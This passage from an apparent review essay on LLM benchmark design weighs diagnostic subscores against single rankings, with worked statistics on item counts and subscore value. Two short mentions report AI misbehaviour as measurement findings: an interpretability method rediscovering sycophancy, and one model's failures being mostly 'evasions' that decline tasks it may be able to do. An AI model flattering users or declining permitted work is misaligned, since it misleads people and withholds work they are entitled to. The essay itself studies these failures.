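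The levels run from 0 to "5 or above", and each step up is supposed to leave about a tenth as many people able to answer. Five of the researchers rated a sample of 50 questions for each scale, and their consensus closely matched GPT-4o's ratings.

Zhou and colleagues then tested 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. For each model and scale, they fitted an S-shaped curve showing how the success rate falls as the demand rises. To find the success rate at level 3 for logic, for example, they used only questions whose other demands were 3 or lower, so that failures would mostly come from the logic demand. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time.

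Unlike an average, a model's ability score doesn't depend on how many hard questions a benchmark has. Llama 3.1 405B answered 62% of one set of science questions correctly, and its ability score in natural science was 4.3. If the set contained 500 copies of every level-5 question, the model's average would fall below 40%, but its ability score would still be 4.3.

One of the paper's examples can show how a forecast works. It gives four premises (all A are B, some B are C, no C is D, every D is E) and asks what follows about A and E. The correct answer is that nothing does. The question might rate 4 for logic and 0 for understanding other people's minds. A small DeepSeek model, R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, has a logic ability of 4.3. In the supplement, Zhou and colleagues turn such a gap into a probability with the formula of the Rasch model:

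1 / (1 + e^−(4.3 − 4)) = 0.57.

The model is slightly more likely than not to handle the logic. For a typical GSM8K problem, which rates 1 for logic, the same formula gives a probability of 0.96.

A full forecast combines 18 such probabilities with the guessing rating. An ordinary average of them reached an AUC of 0.741, while an average that gives low values more weight reached 0.757. This small difference makes sense because a single demand far above a model's ability can make it fail.

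The abilities also help explain why the DeepSeek model scored so differently on four tests that all count as tests of reasoning: 90.5% on GSM8K, 61.8% on the easy version of a math test called OlymMATH, 59.1% on GPQA and 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH. GPQA requires less reasoning than the easy OlymMATH but more scientific knowledge. Averaging the four into a "reasoning" subscore would give 56%, which is close to only two of the scores.

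### How much the extra ratings add

The paper's main forecasts don't use the abilities. They come from a program that learns, separately for each model, which combinations of ratings led to failure on past questions. Zhou and colleagues tested it on new questions from familiar tasks, on tasks missing from its training data, and on whole benchmarks missing from it. They compared several sets of ratings, and the table shows the average AUC:

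| Forecast based on | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's average accuracy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One difficulty rating per question | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| All 19 ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The six most useful ratings | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Unusualness, amount of material and guessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Six kinds of work, such as summarizing | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

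The comparison with average accuracy is less impressive than it looks. GPT-4o scored 98.9% on one of the benchmarks and 27.2% on another, so anyone who knew its separate averages could beat 0.50 on familiar tasks. The single difficulty rating, for which GPT-4o rated how hard each question seemed from 1 to 5, is harder to beat. The full set of ratings beats it by 0.11 on familiar tasks but by only 0.05 on new benchmarks, which are closest to a user's own work.

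More numbers don't always give better forecasts, either. The last row uses a published list of six kinds of work, which also includes retrieving information and reviewing text. The list resembles a list of operations, but forecasts based on it were worse than those based on the single difficulty rating in every column. This may be partly because the questions are mostly exam-like and don't differ much in the kind of work they require. Still, the result suggests that ratings of how much a question demands are more useful for forecasting than labels for the kind of task.

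Three ratings that don't describe ability predicted results on familiar tasks about as well as the difficulty rating did. Some of the full set's success therefore reflects how benchmark makers write questions. But leaving these three out lowered the AUC by only 0.01 to 0.02, so the other ratings contain most of the same information.

Zhou and colleagues also trained a language model to forecast directly from the text of the questions. It did about as well as the ratings on familiar tasks and slightly worse on new ones (0.79 compared with 0.81). Its forecasts were less well calibrated, with an average error of 4 percentage points on familiar tasks compared with 1 point for the ratings. On new benchmarks, the ratings' error rose to 4 points, which is accurate enough to help a company decide which requests a person should check.

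Replacing GPT-4o with DeepSeek-V3 as the rater hardly changed the forecasts, although Abbood and colleagues got very different ratings of everyday knowledge from two raters. A more serious limitation is that the battery has few questions at the top of the scale. The best of the 15 models, OpenAI's o1 from December 2024, solved many of these, so its ability scores above 5 are extrapolated, and measuring stronger models would require harder questions.

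All of these AUC figures describe forecasts of which questions a single model is likely to fail. Someone choosing between two models needs a different kind of evidence.

### Borrowing forecasts from similar models

*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) uses models' results instead of ratings. Saban collected the results of 18 models on tasks from six benchmarks of math, science, general knowledge, programming and following instructions. He kept the 1,253 tasks that at least one of four leading models had failed and sorted them into 25 clusters, mainly by which models failed them. Most clusters mixed tasks from several benchmarks. For example, some science questions were grouped with math problems because the same models tended to fail both.

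Saban then left out one model at a time, rebuilt the clusters from the other 17, and forecast which clusters the missing model would mostly fail. A majority vote of the other models had an average AUC of 0.74. Copying the results of the most similar model reached 0.88, and using the five most similar models reached 0.84.

The nearest-model method's gain over the vote may partly reflect models' overall strength, not just their profiles. The vote gives every model the same forecast, while the nearest-model method can account for both a model's overall strength and an unusual pattern of strengths. The models' pass rates ranged from 4.7% to 76.8%, and a weak model's nearest neighbor is probably also weak. Adjusting the vote for each model's total score would make the comparison fairer.

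The method also depends on having enough data. Twelve of the models had results for only three of the six benchmarks, and Saban filled the gaps with averages. Predictions based on the five most similar models had an AUC between 0.95 and 1.00 for the six models with complete results, but only 0.51, about the same as chance, for one of the others, Yi-34B. The six with complete results all came from OpenAI or Anthropic, so they may have been easier to predict because the data included closely related models. Saban does not claim that clusters built from weaker models would work for much stronger ones.

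Measuring how similar two models' failures are requires results from both, so Saban's suggestion that users could anticipate a new model's weaknesses without any testing seems too optimistic. Still, the testing can be brief. With 50 tasks spread over the clusters, he could correctly order about 90% of pairs of clusters by a new model's weakness on them, compared with 67% for 50 random tasks. With 100 tasks, spreading them over the six benchmarks worked slightly better than over the clusters.

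### From commonsense tests to other language tasks

Gevers and Daelemans (2026) studied the choice between models more directly in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on four well-known commonsense benchmarks: WinoGrande, HellaSwag, Social IQA and Physical IQA. They checked whether the scores predicted the models' ranking on eight other tasks that also require unstated knowledge. These include False Beliefs, which has questions about people who are mistaken about a situation, and TRIP, which tests whether models can judge if events in short stories are physically plausible. Others involve sarcasm, indirect requests and reasoning about time in dialogues.

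With so many combinations of benchmarks and tasks, a few high correlations would appear by chance. After a correction for the number of comparisons, the significant positive correlations were mostly with False Beliefs and TRIP, and less consistently with Sarcasm. The highest highlighted correlation was 0.88, between WinoGrande and False Beliefs. Some correlations with a task about implied meanings were significantly negative.

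Gevers and Daelemans then adjusted for model size, model family and scores on three tests unrelated to common sense, and no correlation remained significant. Commonsense scores may still measure more than general ability. Some of the estimated correlations remained large, and with 23 models and so many adjustments, even a fairly strong relationship could fail to reach significance.

A user who picked a model by its commonsense scores would often have missed the best models for their task. Gevers and Daelemans compared the top three models on each benchmark with the top three on each task. They measured overlap as the number of models on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The average overlap never exceeded 0.25. Two lists that share one model score 0.20, and two random lists would average about 0.08. A model's rank also differed by an average of six places between a benchmark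 and a task, compared with 7.7 if the 23 models were ranked at random.

Part of this disagreement is noise. One of the eight tasks has 31 questions and two others have about 60. On a 60-question test, a score of 50% has a standard error of 6.5 points, which is easily enough to change the top three.

Gevers and Daelemans also tried to forecast results for a model family they had left out. They measured success by R², which is 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for forecasts no better than guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. For accuracy on False Beliefs, R² was −0.28 when they used only model size and the three general tests, and 0.48 when they added an average of commonsense scores. On TRIP, it rose from 0.04 to 0.45. For sarcasm, it was negative with or without the commonsense scores, despite the earlier correlations.

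The commonsense tests thus added useful information for some tasks. But the score that helped was itself an average, so the result supports using a more relevant average instead of a general one, which is not quite the same as supporting a profile. The benchmarks' labels were also a poor guide to which tasks their scores would predict. Overall, benchmarks and tasks of the same type (social or physical) correlated less strongly than other pairs, so a user who chose scores from a profile by their labels would often have chosen weaker predictors.

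### Public scores and hidden tests

The same problem affects agents, which are models that plan and use tools over many steps. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) cite a contest in which 149 teams built agents for industrial maintenance. The organizers ranked teams on a public leaderboard and later on a hidden test. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.69 across 20 teams on the planning track and −0.13 across 13 teams on the execution track. The 95% interval for the execution track ran from −0.64 to 0.45, so Patel and colleagues treat that result as only suggestive.

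On the planning track, the 20 teams had only eight different public scores, so the public leaderboard could not correctly order the tied teams, whatever it measured.

Patel and colleagues argue that leaderboards should rank agents by predictive validity, meaning how well results on one set of tasks forecast results on another. Their proposed score is

α × mean − β × instability of rank − γ × spread of scores,

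where the instability is how much an agent's rank changes on new tasks, and the three weights are still to be fitted. They also say what would refute their position. One such result would be a correlation of at least 0.85 between old and new rankings in two of three tests, which use held-out tasks, new types of equipment and reworded requests.

They report no new experiments, and the contest shows that a total can forecast badly, but not that a profile would have forecast better. The proposed score is also still a single number, and the imaginary models X and Y would tie on it.

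### When one number is enough

People who prefer a single score can reply that profiles rarely change a decision. If one model is much stronger than another overall, it will probably also be better at a new task, and a profile adds little. On this view, profiles matter mainly when users are choosing between models of similar strength.

The one-factor model supports this in theory. Suppose that general ability accounts for 64% of the variance on a new task, and that a profile contains a score that captures half of the rest. If the forecaster knows both exactly and all quantities are normally distributed, these are the chances of naming the better of two models:

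| Gap in general ability | General score only | General score and profile |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% |
| One standard deviation | 83% | 86% |
| Two standard deviations | 97% | 97% |

The 75% figure assumes that the profile captures something the new task requires. If the rest of the variance comes from chance or a quirk of one dataset, the figure stays at 50%.

None of these studies sorted pairs of models by how far apart they were in strength, so they offer only indirect evidence. Gevers and Daelemans' results count somewhat against the first half of the argument. Their largest model had about 70 times as many parameters as their smallest, yet predictions of False Beliefs scores from size and general scores together were less accurate than a constant guess. This may be partly because their general tests included graduate-level science and abstract algebra, on which small models probably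 score close to chance. Size is also an imperfect measure of strength. Kearns found that predictions from size alone were much less accurate than predictions from scores on other tasks.

The contest fits the second half, because its public score left many teams tied and so couldn't separate close rivals. But no one tested whether a profile could have separated them. Saban's forecasts were best for a few fairly capable models, which is encouraging, but he forecast each model's weak clusters rather than which of two models would win.

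A direct test would take pairs of models with nearly equal averages and count how often the model with the higher score on the most relevant subtest also does better on a new task. Gevers and Daelemans' 23 models form 253 pairs, which would be a good start, but their tasks would need more questions, because with 60 the order of two closely matched models is mostly luck.

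## How diagnostic and ranking benchmarks are built, and what each gives up

Ranking two closely matched models on one operation takes far more than 60 questions, and a profile needs that many for every operation it reports. Benchmark makers therefore have to decide early whether they mainly want to rank models or find where each one fails. The two aims lead to different choices at almost every step.

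| Step | Ranking benchmark | Diagnostic benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing items | Items that some models solve and others don't | Items that isolate one operation, even if every model passes |
| Allocating items | Spread over many kinds of task, mostly near the models' level | A minimum number for each operation |
| Controls | The same prompts, tools and settings for every model | Also matched items that differ in one respect, and checks on format and guessing |
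| Scoring | One scale, with weights fixed in advance | A separate score for each operation, and for content and format |
| Reporting | A total with its margin of error | Subscores with margins of error that allow for the number of comparisons, plus examples of failures |
| Retiring items | When every model passes them | When they leak or prove faulty |

An item that every model passes or every model fails can't affect a ranking. When Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026), in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, analyzed 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, they removed 85 that none of their 29 models had solved. They used an extension of the Rasch model in which an item's contribution to precision is

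a² × P × (1 − P),

where P is the model's chance of solving the item and a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The contribution is largest when P is 0.5. For models that solve an item 95% of the time, it is less than a fifth as large, so a ranking benchmark would need more than five such items to replace one of medium difficulty. A diagnostic benchmark may still want the easy items. If a new or compressed version of a model starts to fail them, its developer will want to know.

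The usual way of screening items can also make a benchmark less useful for diagnosis. *Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recommends a check from educational testing that flags an item if success on it correlates weakly or negatively with success on the rest of the benchmark. A flagged item may have a wrong answer key, but an item that tests a separate ability should also correlate weakly with the rest. Dropping every flagged item therefore leaves a test that seems to measure one general ability, partly because the screening removed the evidence of any other. Comparing each item only with others that test the same operation avoids this.

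### How many items a subscore needs

Suppose two models have true accuracies of 72.5% and 67.5% on one operation, and a tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. The number of items required is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / gap².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. V is the variance of the difference between the two models' scores on a single item. If the models' successes are unrelated, V is the sum of their separate variances, 0.725 × 0.275 + 0.675 × 0.325 = 0.419, and

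n = 7.85 × 0.419 / 0.05² ≈ 1,300.

A profile of ten operations would then need about 13,000 items. The number of items needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference to be detected, so detecting a difference of 2.5 points would take four times as many.

Testers can reduce this number by giving both models the same items and comparing their answers one by one, as Miller (2024) recommends in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Items that both models solve, or that both fail, don't show which is better. In this example, the models disagree on 42% of the items if their successes are unrelated. If their successes correlate at 0.5, they disagree on only 21%, V falls to 0.210, and about 660 items per operation are enough, or 6,600 for ten operations. The reduction is similar in real data. Kotawala (2026) studied 40 comparisons from the Open LLM Leaderboard in *Resolution Diagnostics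 for Paired LLM Evaluation* and found that the median comparison needed 2.15 times as many items without pairing.

Few benchmarks are this large. The idiom test described earlier has 300 items split among three operations. Even with pairing, it could reliably detect a gap only if the gap were at least 7 points in the total score or 13 points in a subscore.

Asking each question several times and averaging the results also reduces noise, because a model's answers are partly random. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, averaging two answers per question reduces the variance by a third, and averaging four reduces it by half. More answers can't reduce it by more than two thirds, because the remaining variance comes from the choice of questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that the randomness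 of answers is typically the larger source of noise, and that averaging it out lets controlled experiments detect differences several times smaller. This takes more computing time but doesn't require new questions.

Related questions provide less information than the same number of independent ones. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Miller found that its true standard error was about three times the estimate obtained by treating the questions as independent, so the 9,622 questions provide only about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. Diagnostic benchmarks often have this problem because they reuse content to make operations comparable. Ten extraction questions about the same sentence add much less information than one question about each of ten sentences.

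Ranking benchmarks also have trouble separating models with close scores, even though they put all their items into one score. Kotawala found that MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with 12,032 questions, is too small to detect gaps as small as four of the nine it shows between neighbors in its top ten. The number rises to six when the calculation accounts for the grouping of questions by subject. In another public comparison, *evalci* (2026) found that a third of the gaps between neighboring models were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Only 16.0% of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so most give readers no way to tell whether a gap is significant.

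### Weaknesses that appear by chance

A profile makes many comparisons at once, and each is another chance of a false alarm. If two models are equally good at all ten operations and a tester compares them on each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false difference is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%.

A table of 20 models and ten operations has 200 cells. If a tester checks at the 5% significance level whether each cell differs from the score expected from the model's total, about ten will stand out by chance, and about half of those will look like weaknesses.

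The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With ten operations, each must pass at the 0.5% level, which raises the number of items needed per operation from 660 to about 1,100. A less strict correction limits the share of false alarms among the flagged cells, which may suit a developer who only wants a list of things to investigate.

Looking for a model's worst operation creates the same problem even without a formal test. Suppose a model can solve exactly 70% of all possible items for each of ten operations, and it is tested on 100 items per operation. Each subscore has a standard error of 4.6 points, and the lowest of the ten will be about 63% on average. If the developer then trains the model for a month on the lowest-scoring operation and the training has no effect, its score on new items will still probably return to about 70%, and the training will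 seem to have worked. Testing the model on fresh items before training would prevent this mistake.

### When the total is the better guide

Makers of school and professional exams have dealt with unreliable subscores for decades. In *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, Haberman (2008) proposed reporting a subscore only if the observed subscore estimates the true subscore with a smaller mean squared error than the total score does. The true subscore is the average a test-taker would get over an unlimited number of similar items.

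Sinharay (2019), in *Added Value of Subscores and Hypothesis Testing*, judges whether a subscore adds value by comparing two numbers between 0 and 1. The first is the subscore's reliability, the share of the variation in true subscores that the observed subscore accounts for. The second is the share of that same variation that the total score accounts for. *Module 38 Subscores III Predicting Subscore Value* (2025) divides the first number by the second and calls the result a value-added ratio. If the ratio is below 1, the total score predicts the true subscore better than the observed subscore does.

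A total can win because it contains more items. Someone estimating how well a model explains idioms loses something by including its extraction and classification scores, but if the three skills are closely related, the reduction in noise may be worth more. Benton (2012), in *Calculating the number of marks needed in a subtest to make reporting subscores worthwhile*, derives a formula for k subtests of equal reliability r, whose true scores correlate with each other at c. When his correlations are squared, the total accounts for

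r × (1 + (k − 1)c)² / (k × (1 + (k − 1)rc))

of the variation in a true subscore, and the subscore itself accounts for r.

Consider an invented idiom test with three operations on which models average 70%, with a standard deviation of 10 points between their true scores on each operation. These are the shares for different numbers of items:

| Items per operation | Subscore | Total, if skills correlate at 0.8 | Total, if skills correlate at 0.95 |
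|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| 50 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 400 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.95 |

With 50 items per operation, a model's total score, adjusted for how hard explaining is, predicts its skill at explaining better than its explanation score does. The explanation score becomes the better predictor at 76 items per operation if the skills correlate at 0.8, and at about 390 if they correlate at 0.95. These numbers also depend on which models are tested. Among leading models, whose true scores might have a standard deviation of only 5 points, each operation would need four times as many items.

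Subscores often fail this test in practice. Benton cites an analysis of 94 subtests from 25 exams. Only 16 of the subtests added anything to the total, and all 16 had at least 20 marks. From English school exams in biology, chemistry and physics, he estimates that pupils' true abilities in two of these sciences correlate at about 0.9, so each science needs at least 60 marks to justify its own score. He warns that subscores that fail the test could lead pupils to spend time on topics they are already good at.

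Haberman also considered estimates that combine the subscore with the total. These use all the information, but Benton points out that each may largely repeat the total.

Haberman's criterion is compatible with the earlier argument for diagnostic benchmarks in a world with only one ability. *CASMA Research Report 33* (2022) argues that subscores have no statistical justification if all items measure the same trait. But the benchmark's makers can still measure each operation's difficulty once, using many models, and publish it with the total. They don't need a separate noisy subscore for every model. Haberman's criterion tests whether a subscore gives information specific to one model, which a claim of separate strengths requires.

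### A check on real subscores

Humanity's Last Exam reports scores in eight subject areas, such as mathematics and chemistry. Sharma and colleagues tested whether these scores reflect distinct abilities. They removed the questions that no model solved, which left 428. They also simulated tests of the same size for imaginary models with a single ability, to learn how much structure noise alone would produce.

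The subject labels explained 3.5% of the variance in the main patterns of answers, but this is little evidence of separate abilities, because the labels explained 3.1% on average in simulated data with only one ability. In simulations, this check detected separate abilities correlated at 0.8 about 79% of the time, so its failure to find them in the real data is informative.

In another check, however, the models' accuracies in two subjects typically had a rank correlation of 0.43, whereas a single ability plus noise would give about 0.68. Only 0.6% of the datasets simulated with one ability had a correlation that low. Multiplying this probability by four, to correct for the four checks, raises it to 2.4%. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the subject scores don't support claims of distinct capabilities, although rankings do shift between subjects more than one ability predicts. The evidence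 for those shifts deserves some weight, but the subscores can hardly show what the shifts consist of, because engineering has only 18 of these questions, chemistry 22 and physics 26.

The total score is also much less precise for the strongest models, where a buyer is most likely to need precision.

### Eight recommendations and one request

The review by Bean and colleagues ends with eight recommendations, each with a checklist. Benchmark makers should define what they want to measure, measure only that, choose representative items, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for the possibility that models saw the items in training, compare models statistically, analyze errors, and justify the test's validity. Several checklist entries are directly relevant to diagnosis, including measuring sub-components separately, checking the effect of answer formats, and analyzing whether failures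 come from something the test wasn't meant to measure.

Bean and colleagues apply the list to GSM8K, whose makers say its math problems are difficult because they require both reading comprehension and logical reasoning. Bean and colleagues would rate how much each problem demands of each skill. They would also let models answer with an expression such as "3 × 14 + 6" and have a program evaluate it, so that arithmetic mistakes don't affect a score for reasoning.

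The recommendations are based on the judgment of 29 expert reviewers, and the review didn't test whether benchmarks that follow the recommendations predict performance better. Two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement), so the review's percentages are approximate. But most of the advice takes little effort to follow, and it would improve a ranking benchmark as much as a diagnostic one.

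Jiang, Zhang and colleagues ask benchmark makers to publish results for every item: the question, the model's response, the score and the test conditions. They compare a benchmark that reports only totals to an exam that reports only the class average. They have started OpenEval, a public collection of such data.

Item-level data would remove much of the conflict between the two designs. Paired comparisons are impossible without it, because two totals don't show which items the models disagreed on. It also lets outsiders regroup the items when the original labels turn out not to match any real ability, as happened with the questions about time. And it shows when a benchmark has stopped working. By 2023, RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used test of offensive output, could no longer distinguish between several versions of GPT, but safety researchers were still using it after 2024.

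Published questions can end up in training data, so Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some items secret. Developers could still publish the scores for those items, with a number and an operation label in place of the text. Readers could then make paired comparisons and calculate subscores, but they couldn't examine the errors themselves.

### Searching for weak spots automatically

Labels chosen in advance can only reveal weaknesses that somebody thought of. Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, look for them inside the model instead. They use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks down a model's internal activity into thousands of features. Ideally each feature corresponds to one concept, and a language model gives it a name. A model's score on a concept is then a weighted average,

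concept score = sum of (item score × activation) / sum of activations,

where the activation is how strongly the concept is present while the model reads the item. Suppose a concept has activations of 4, 1 and 0 on three items, and the model fails the first and solves the others. Its score on the concept is 1/5, or 20%, although it solved two of the three items. A score close to zero counts as a gap.

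The same activations can also show which concepts a set of benchmarks leaves out. Bohacek and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to examine ten benchmarks and found that the best-covered concepts included discussions of English Premier League football and the start of a new conversation. Another 314 concepts, about 1% of the total, were missing from all ten. Some were legal concepts, and others concerned an assistant's own instructions and limits. A math test doesn't need to cover these, but a company that tests a customer-service assistant with all ten benchmarks might want to know that they are missing.

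The method rediscovered known weaknesses such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, which suggests that it works. But the dictionary for Llama has more than 45,000 concepts, so some will score low by chance. If a model solves half of all items, and only three items contain a given concept, it will fail all three by chance one time in eight. A low score also doesn't show that the concept caused the failures, since hard items may share it for other reasons. A language model judged between 4.9% and 34.5% of the Llama concepts relevant, depending on the benchmark. The gaps are best treated as suggestions for new items that test the suspected weaknesses directly.

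### Reading the failures

A low score can have a cause that subscores don't reveal. Li, Yuan and Xu (2026), in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, describe a model whose score on BIG-Bench Hard fell by almost half, to 25.14, after further training. The model often gave the right answer and then kept writing, because an error in the training setup had stopped it from learning when to end, though the drop suggested worse reasoning and a need for different training data. Li and colleagues had labeled the items by the information they supply, the type of task, the operations needed to solve them and the form of answer they require, and the answer-form labels led them to the cause. They corrected the error without changing the data, and the score rose to 66.44, higher than before the extra training.

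A profile organized only by kind of reasoning would have shown low scores in many categories and might have misled the developers. Labeling questions by the form of the answer was useful, but confirming the cause still required reading what the model wrote.

Vira and Harris (2026), in *Spatial Competence Benchmark*, make this kind of reading part of the benchmark. Their 22 tasks cover inferring geometric structure from rules, constructing objects, and planning sequences of actions. They print a total, a score for each of the three groups, and the causes of failure. For every attempt that scores below 0.6, a language model chooses one of five labels:

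- Evasion: the model declines the task or returns an empty answer.
- Misframing: it solves an easier problem.
- Overthinking: it reasons at length but never produces a usable answer.
- Local-only: each part looks right, but the whole breaks a constraint.
- Near-miss: the answer is mostly correct and fails a single check.

Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.2 tie at 57.6% overall. Gemini leads on inferring structure, 81.3% to 74.7%, and GPT-5.2 leads on planning, 50.0% to 39.0%. The two models may differ as Models X and Y do, but they could easily have the same strengths and weaknesses. The groups have only 75 and 39 items, and each gap is about as large as its standard error if the models' results are independent.

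The models differ more in their failure labels. Without tools, 68% of GPT-5.2's failures were evasions, while 68% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's were local-only. These failures call for different remedies, since a model that declines a task may be able to do it. When GPT-5.2 could run code and search the web, evasions fell to 44% of its failures and its total score rose by 6.8 points.

Such labels depend on the judge, which must choose one cause even when a failure has two. The judge also sees the reasoning of some models but not of Gemini, which doesn't expose it. In a different setting, *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, 2026) found that a model acting as judge changed its verdict on 16.2% of items when asked again, even with its randomness set to zero. Repeating the labeling and having people label a sample would show how reliable a figure like 68% is.

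### A total and a breakdown together

*OfficePrism*, by Liu, Luo and colleagues (forthcoming, 2027), combines both designs in a test of office work. Its 420 tasks cover seven business functions, such as finance and human resources, at three levels. Level 1 tasks make one direct request. Level 2 tasks include a step that depends on the result of an earlier one. Level 3 tasks combine several complications, such as filtering records and acting only if a condition holds. Each task stays within one function, so a failure can't come from coordinating several departments.

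The benchmark tested 124 configurations, each a language model with a harness (the software that lets it use tools) and a way of presenting the tools. The median total was 67.9%, and the median scores for levels 1, 2 and 3 were 83.8%, 71.8% and 56.6%. Every configuration scored highest on level 1, and 122 scored higher on level 2 than on level 3. A single ability tested on increasingly difficult tasks would produce this pattern. The level scores therefore reveal little about each configuration's particular strengths, but a company can see from them that a system with a respectable total may fail almost half of the complicated requests.

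The benchmark is organized by function, but its main results don't give a score for each one. Each function has between 55 and 76 tasks. With 60 tasks, even a paired comparison would reliably detect only gaps of about 17 points or more, so seven function scores for every configuration would be very noisy. The makers also chose 120 of the tasks partly by how models performed in a pilot, which may improve the comparison of systems but makes the pass rates harder to apply to ordinary office work.

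*OfficePrism* splits each result differently, checking the answer and the final state of the database separately. Many tasks are only requests for information, so the correct final state is an unchanged database, and an agent that did nothing would pass that check. This may partly explain why no configuration scored below 73.6% on the database check, while the lowest answer score was 24.8%. Grynets and colleagues recommend running a do-nothing agent as a control before trusting any score. The total score in *OfficePrism* avoids the problem by requiring both parts to be right.

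### The case for ranking

Few buyers can test every model on the market. Even Grynets and colleagues, who refuse to publish a universal ranking, assume that a team has already made a shortlist from public leaderboards before it runs tests like theirs of database migration, document search and office automation. Their results show why local tests are worth the trouble. A change that improved the sorting of users' requests by 4.6 points in one deployment made it 3.4 points worse in another, which no public ranking or profile would have predicted.

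Rankings can also be quite reliable, depending on what is being ranked. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) studied 22 agent benchmarks in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*. Here reliability means the share of variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between the things being ranked. It was between 0.94 and 0.99 for complete systems (a model with a fixed harness), but between 0.15 and 0.84 for the underlying models, because a different harness can favor a different model. When the number of harnesses was the limit, even infinitely many similar tasks would have raised reliability by less than 0.1.

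Drawing tasks from more benchmarks helped more. For rankings meant to apply across many kinds of agent task, taking the same total number of tasks from nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. This is where the ranking and diagnostic designs conflict most clearly. With 900 tasks in total, a general ranking should use about 100 from each benchmark, but finding out what a model fails at takes several hundred tasks for each operation, so 900 would cover only one or two operations.

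Profiles are also easy to quote selectively. If five models are equally good and a benchmark reports ten independent subscores, each model has an 89% chance of coming first on at least one of them by luck. Most developers could then truthfully advertise a first place. A total with weights fixed in advance gives them less to choose from, although the benchmark's makers still choose the weights.

A benchmark that publishes its subscores can leave that decision to users. The publisher who mainly wants idioms marked could give extraction 80% of the weight and the other two operations 10% each, which puts Model X 28 points ahead of Model Y. These weights make the total less precise, because most of it now depends on a third of the items. With 100 items per operation and scores near 70%, the standard error of the total is 2.6 points with equal weights and 3.7 with the publisher's. The difference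 matters little when the gap is 28 points, but it might matter to a user choosing between two close models.
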